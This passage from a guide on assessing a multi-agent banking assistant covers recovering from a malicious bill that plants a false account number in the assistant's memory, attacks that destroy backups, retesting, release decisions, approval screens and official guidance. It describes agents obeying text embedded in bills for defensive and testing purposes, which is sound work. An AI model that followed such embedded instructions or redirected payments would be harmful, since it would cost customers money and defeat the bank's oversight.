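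Suppose the bank discovers in April the false account number that a March bill left in the assistant's record. Blocking the biller would not remove it. To recover, the bank would have to:

1. Suspend payments that rely on the record and revoke any permissions that the agents have passed on.
2. Find everything that came from the bill. Besides memories, summaries and permissions, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists search indexes, cached plans and shared files among the places to look.
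3. Correct those entries and warn anyone who received a result based on them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise requires a system to identify every later result that drew on unauthorised access.
4. Repeat April's request with payments disabled, and confirm that the planner chooses the right account.

The bank can find everything that came from the bill only if the system records the source of each entry, so the bank has to set this up before launch.

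Restoring a backup can cause new harm, even though it looks easier. If the backup predates a payment, the restored assistant may have no memory of it and pay again. The backup may also bring back a permission that the bank has since revoked. *Always-On Agents* recommends recording irreversible actions so that a restored agent does not repeat them. The bank's ledger is already such a record, and the payment tool could check it.

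An attacker may also destroy the backups. In tests described in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups survived such attacks only in storage that the compromised agent could not reach. Restoring from that storage worked after all eight attacks tested, but it also erased the one legitimate update that the experimenters had made since the backup. A bank that restored a month-old copy might therefore lose a lot of legitimate work.

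### Retesting after a change

After adding the payee check, the bank should repeat the attack that led to it. It should also test the other routes, rerun the ordinary tasks, and ask someone who knows how the check works to try to get around it. Later changes need different tests.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model obeys text that the old one ignored, or works differently with the other agent | All attacks and ordinary tasks |
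| Prompt | An edit removes a restriction or changes what an agent copies into its messages | Attacks that pass through that agent, and ordinary tasks |
| Tool | The tool gives agents a new way to move money or a new source of text | Every path to and from the tool |
| Membership | A new agent brings new permissions and possibly a new attacker | The threat model first, then every path through the new agent |

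Changing the model requires the fullest retest because the effects are hard to predict, as Malla and Siby found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is a free Python package for automating retests. A team describes a known attack and the outcome the system must guarantee, such as no payment without approval. The software can then run the scenario whenever a developer changes a prompt, model, tool, memory setting or approval step, and report any failure.

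The project is at an early stage, and its description mentions agents and MCP connections but not multi-agent systems. A bank could still use it to test the banking pair as a whole, but would probably have to write its own scenarios for messages between the agents. Regression tests repeat known attacks, so they are good at catching old weaknesses that return but not at finding new ones.

Each scenario also needs enough runs to detect attacks that succeed only occasionally. If a change to the planner's prompt raises an attack's success rate from zero to 5%, a set of 20 independent runs will miss the problem about 36% of the time, and a set of 60 will miss it about 5% of the time. A team that runs each scenario only once after every change would miss the problem 95% of the time, and might blame a later change when the test eventually failed.

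### Choosing what to release

The results rarely point to a simple yes or no. Different findings about the banking assistant would justify different decisions.

| Finding | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The agents sometimes obey bills, but checks outside the models stop every tested route | Limited release with a low payment cap |
| Attacks on scheduled payments still succeed occasionally | Release without the tool that changes them |
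| Customers often need to pay someone new | Human approval for each new payee |
| One customer's details can reach another | No release until the bank has fixed it and tested again |

Apart from not releasing the assistant, removing a permission is usually the most reliable of these choices, because the bank does not have to predict what the model will do. A limited release can also cap some losses. If 200 customers can each make one payment of up to $100 a day, losses from payments cannot exceed $20,000 a day, however often attacks succeed. But a payment cap doesn't limit data leaks, and a pilot without incidents is weak evidence of security if no attacker has noticed the pilot.

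Human approval works only if the person sees what will happen. An approver who reads the planner's summary may see "pay the electricity bill" and miss the changed account number. The approval screen should take the payee and amount directly from the payment call. In Muruaga's design, each approval applies once, to one action with its exact values, so an agent cannot reuse it for a different payment. SEAgent lets users allow a pattern permanently, which saves time, but a user who does this in a hurry could reopen a route that the bank thought it had closed.

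Muruaga's simulated approver recovered 8.8 of the 18.8 percentage points lost to strict enforcement in banking. A real approver would take longer and might approve a fraudulent payment after a hundred legitimate ones.

Before it sees the test results, the bank should write down which ones would prevent a release. Otherwise the people who want to launch will be tempted to explain away each failure, and a cautious reviewer could just as easily keep finding reasons for another test.

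### What official texts ask

The most relevant official text is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, non-binding guidance that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the guidance covers systems that use "one or more" agents, which includes multi-agent systems.

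According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), two of the guidance's main recommendations are that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the banking assistant and many of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, the guidance also asks organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice supports testing recovery before launch.

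Advice can still affect what regulators expect. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, tells organisations to expect more compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

NIST plans more specific advice through a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, described in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (NIST removed "AI" from the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order.) The project proposes separate sets of controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of its October update, the project page listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for multi-agent systems, so assessors cannot yet use the multi-agent set.

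Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act, but paying their bills is not, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the banking assistant unless the bank used it in lending. The Act has no separate cybersecurity rules for multi-agent systems, but the duties still apply to high-risk systems that use several agents.

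### What a credible assessment report contains

A reader who did not take part in the assessment should be able to find:

- **The system:** the exact models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory settings, agents and connections that the assessors tested.
- **The threat model:** the attackers, what they control and know, the protected properties, and a reason for each exclusion.
- **The list of weaknesses:** how the assessors made it, how they ranked the entries, and which ones they did not test.
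- **The tests:** where each attack entered, how many times it ran, and what counted as an attempt and a success. Yang and colleagues also ask for the model specification, execution settings, state of the environment and version of the program that judged the result.
- **The results:** success rates for each goal with their uncertainty, where failed attacks stopped, and how many ordinary tasks the system completed with and without attacks.
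- **Comparisons:** a matched single-agent test, if the report claims that using several agents made the system safer or more dangerous.
- **Defences:** answers to the five questions for each one, with the routes that remain open.
- **Recovery:** what happened when the team practised removing a false entry and restoring a backup.
- **The decision:** what the organisation will release, with which limits, who accepted the remaining risk, and which changes require another test.
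- **The assessors:** who they were, how long they had, and whether they had a stake in the result.

A reader with little time should start with the exclusions and the untested entries. For example, if the report on the banking assistant excludes malicious bills, even a perfect score in every test does not show whether a biller could use one to manipulate the assistant.
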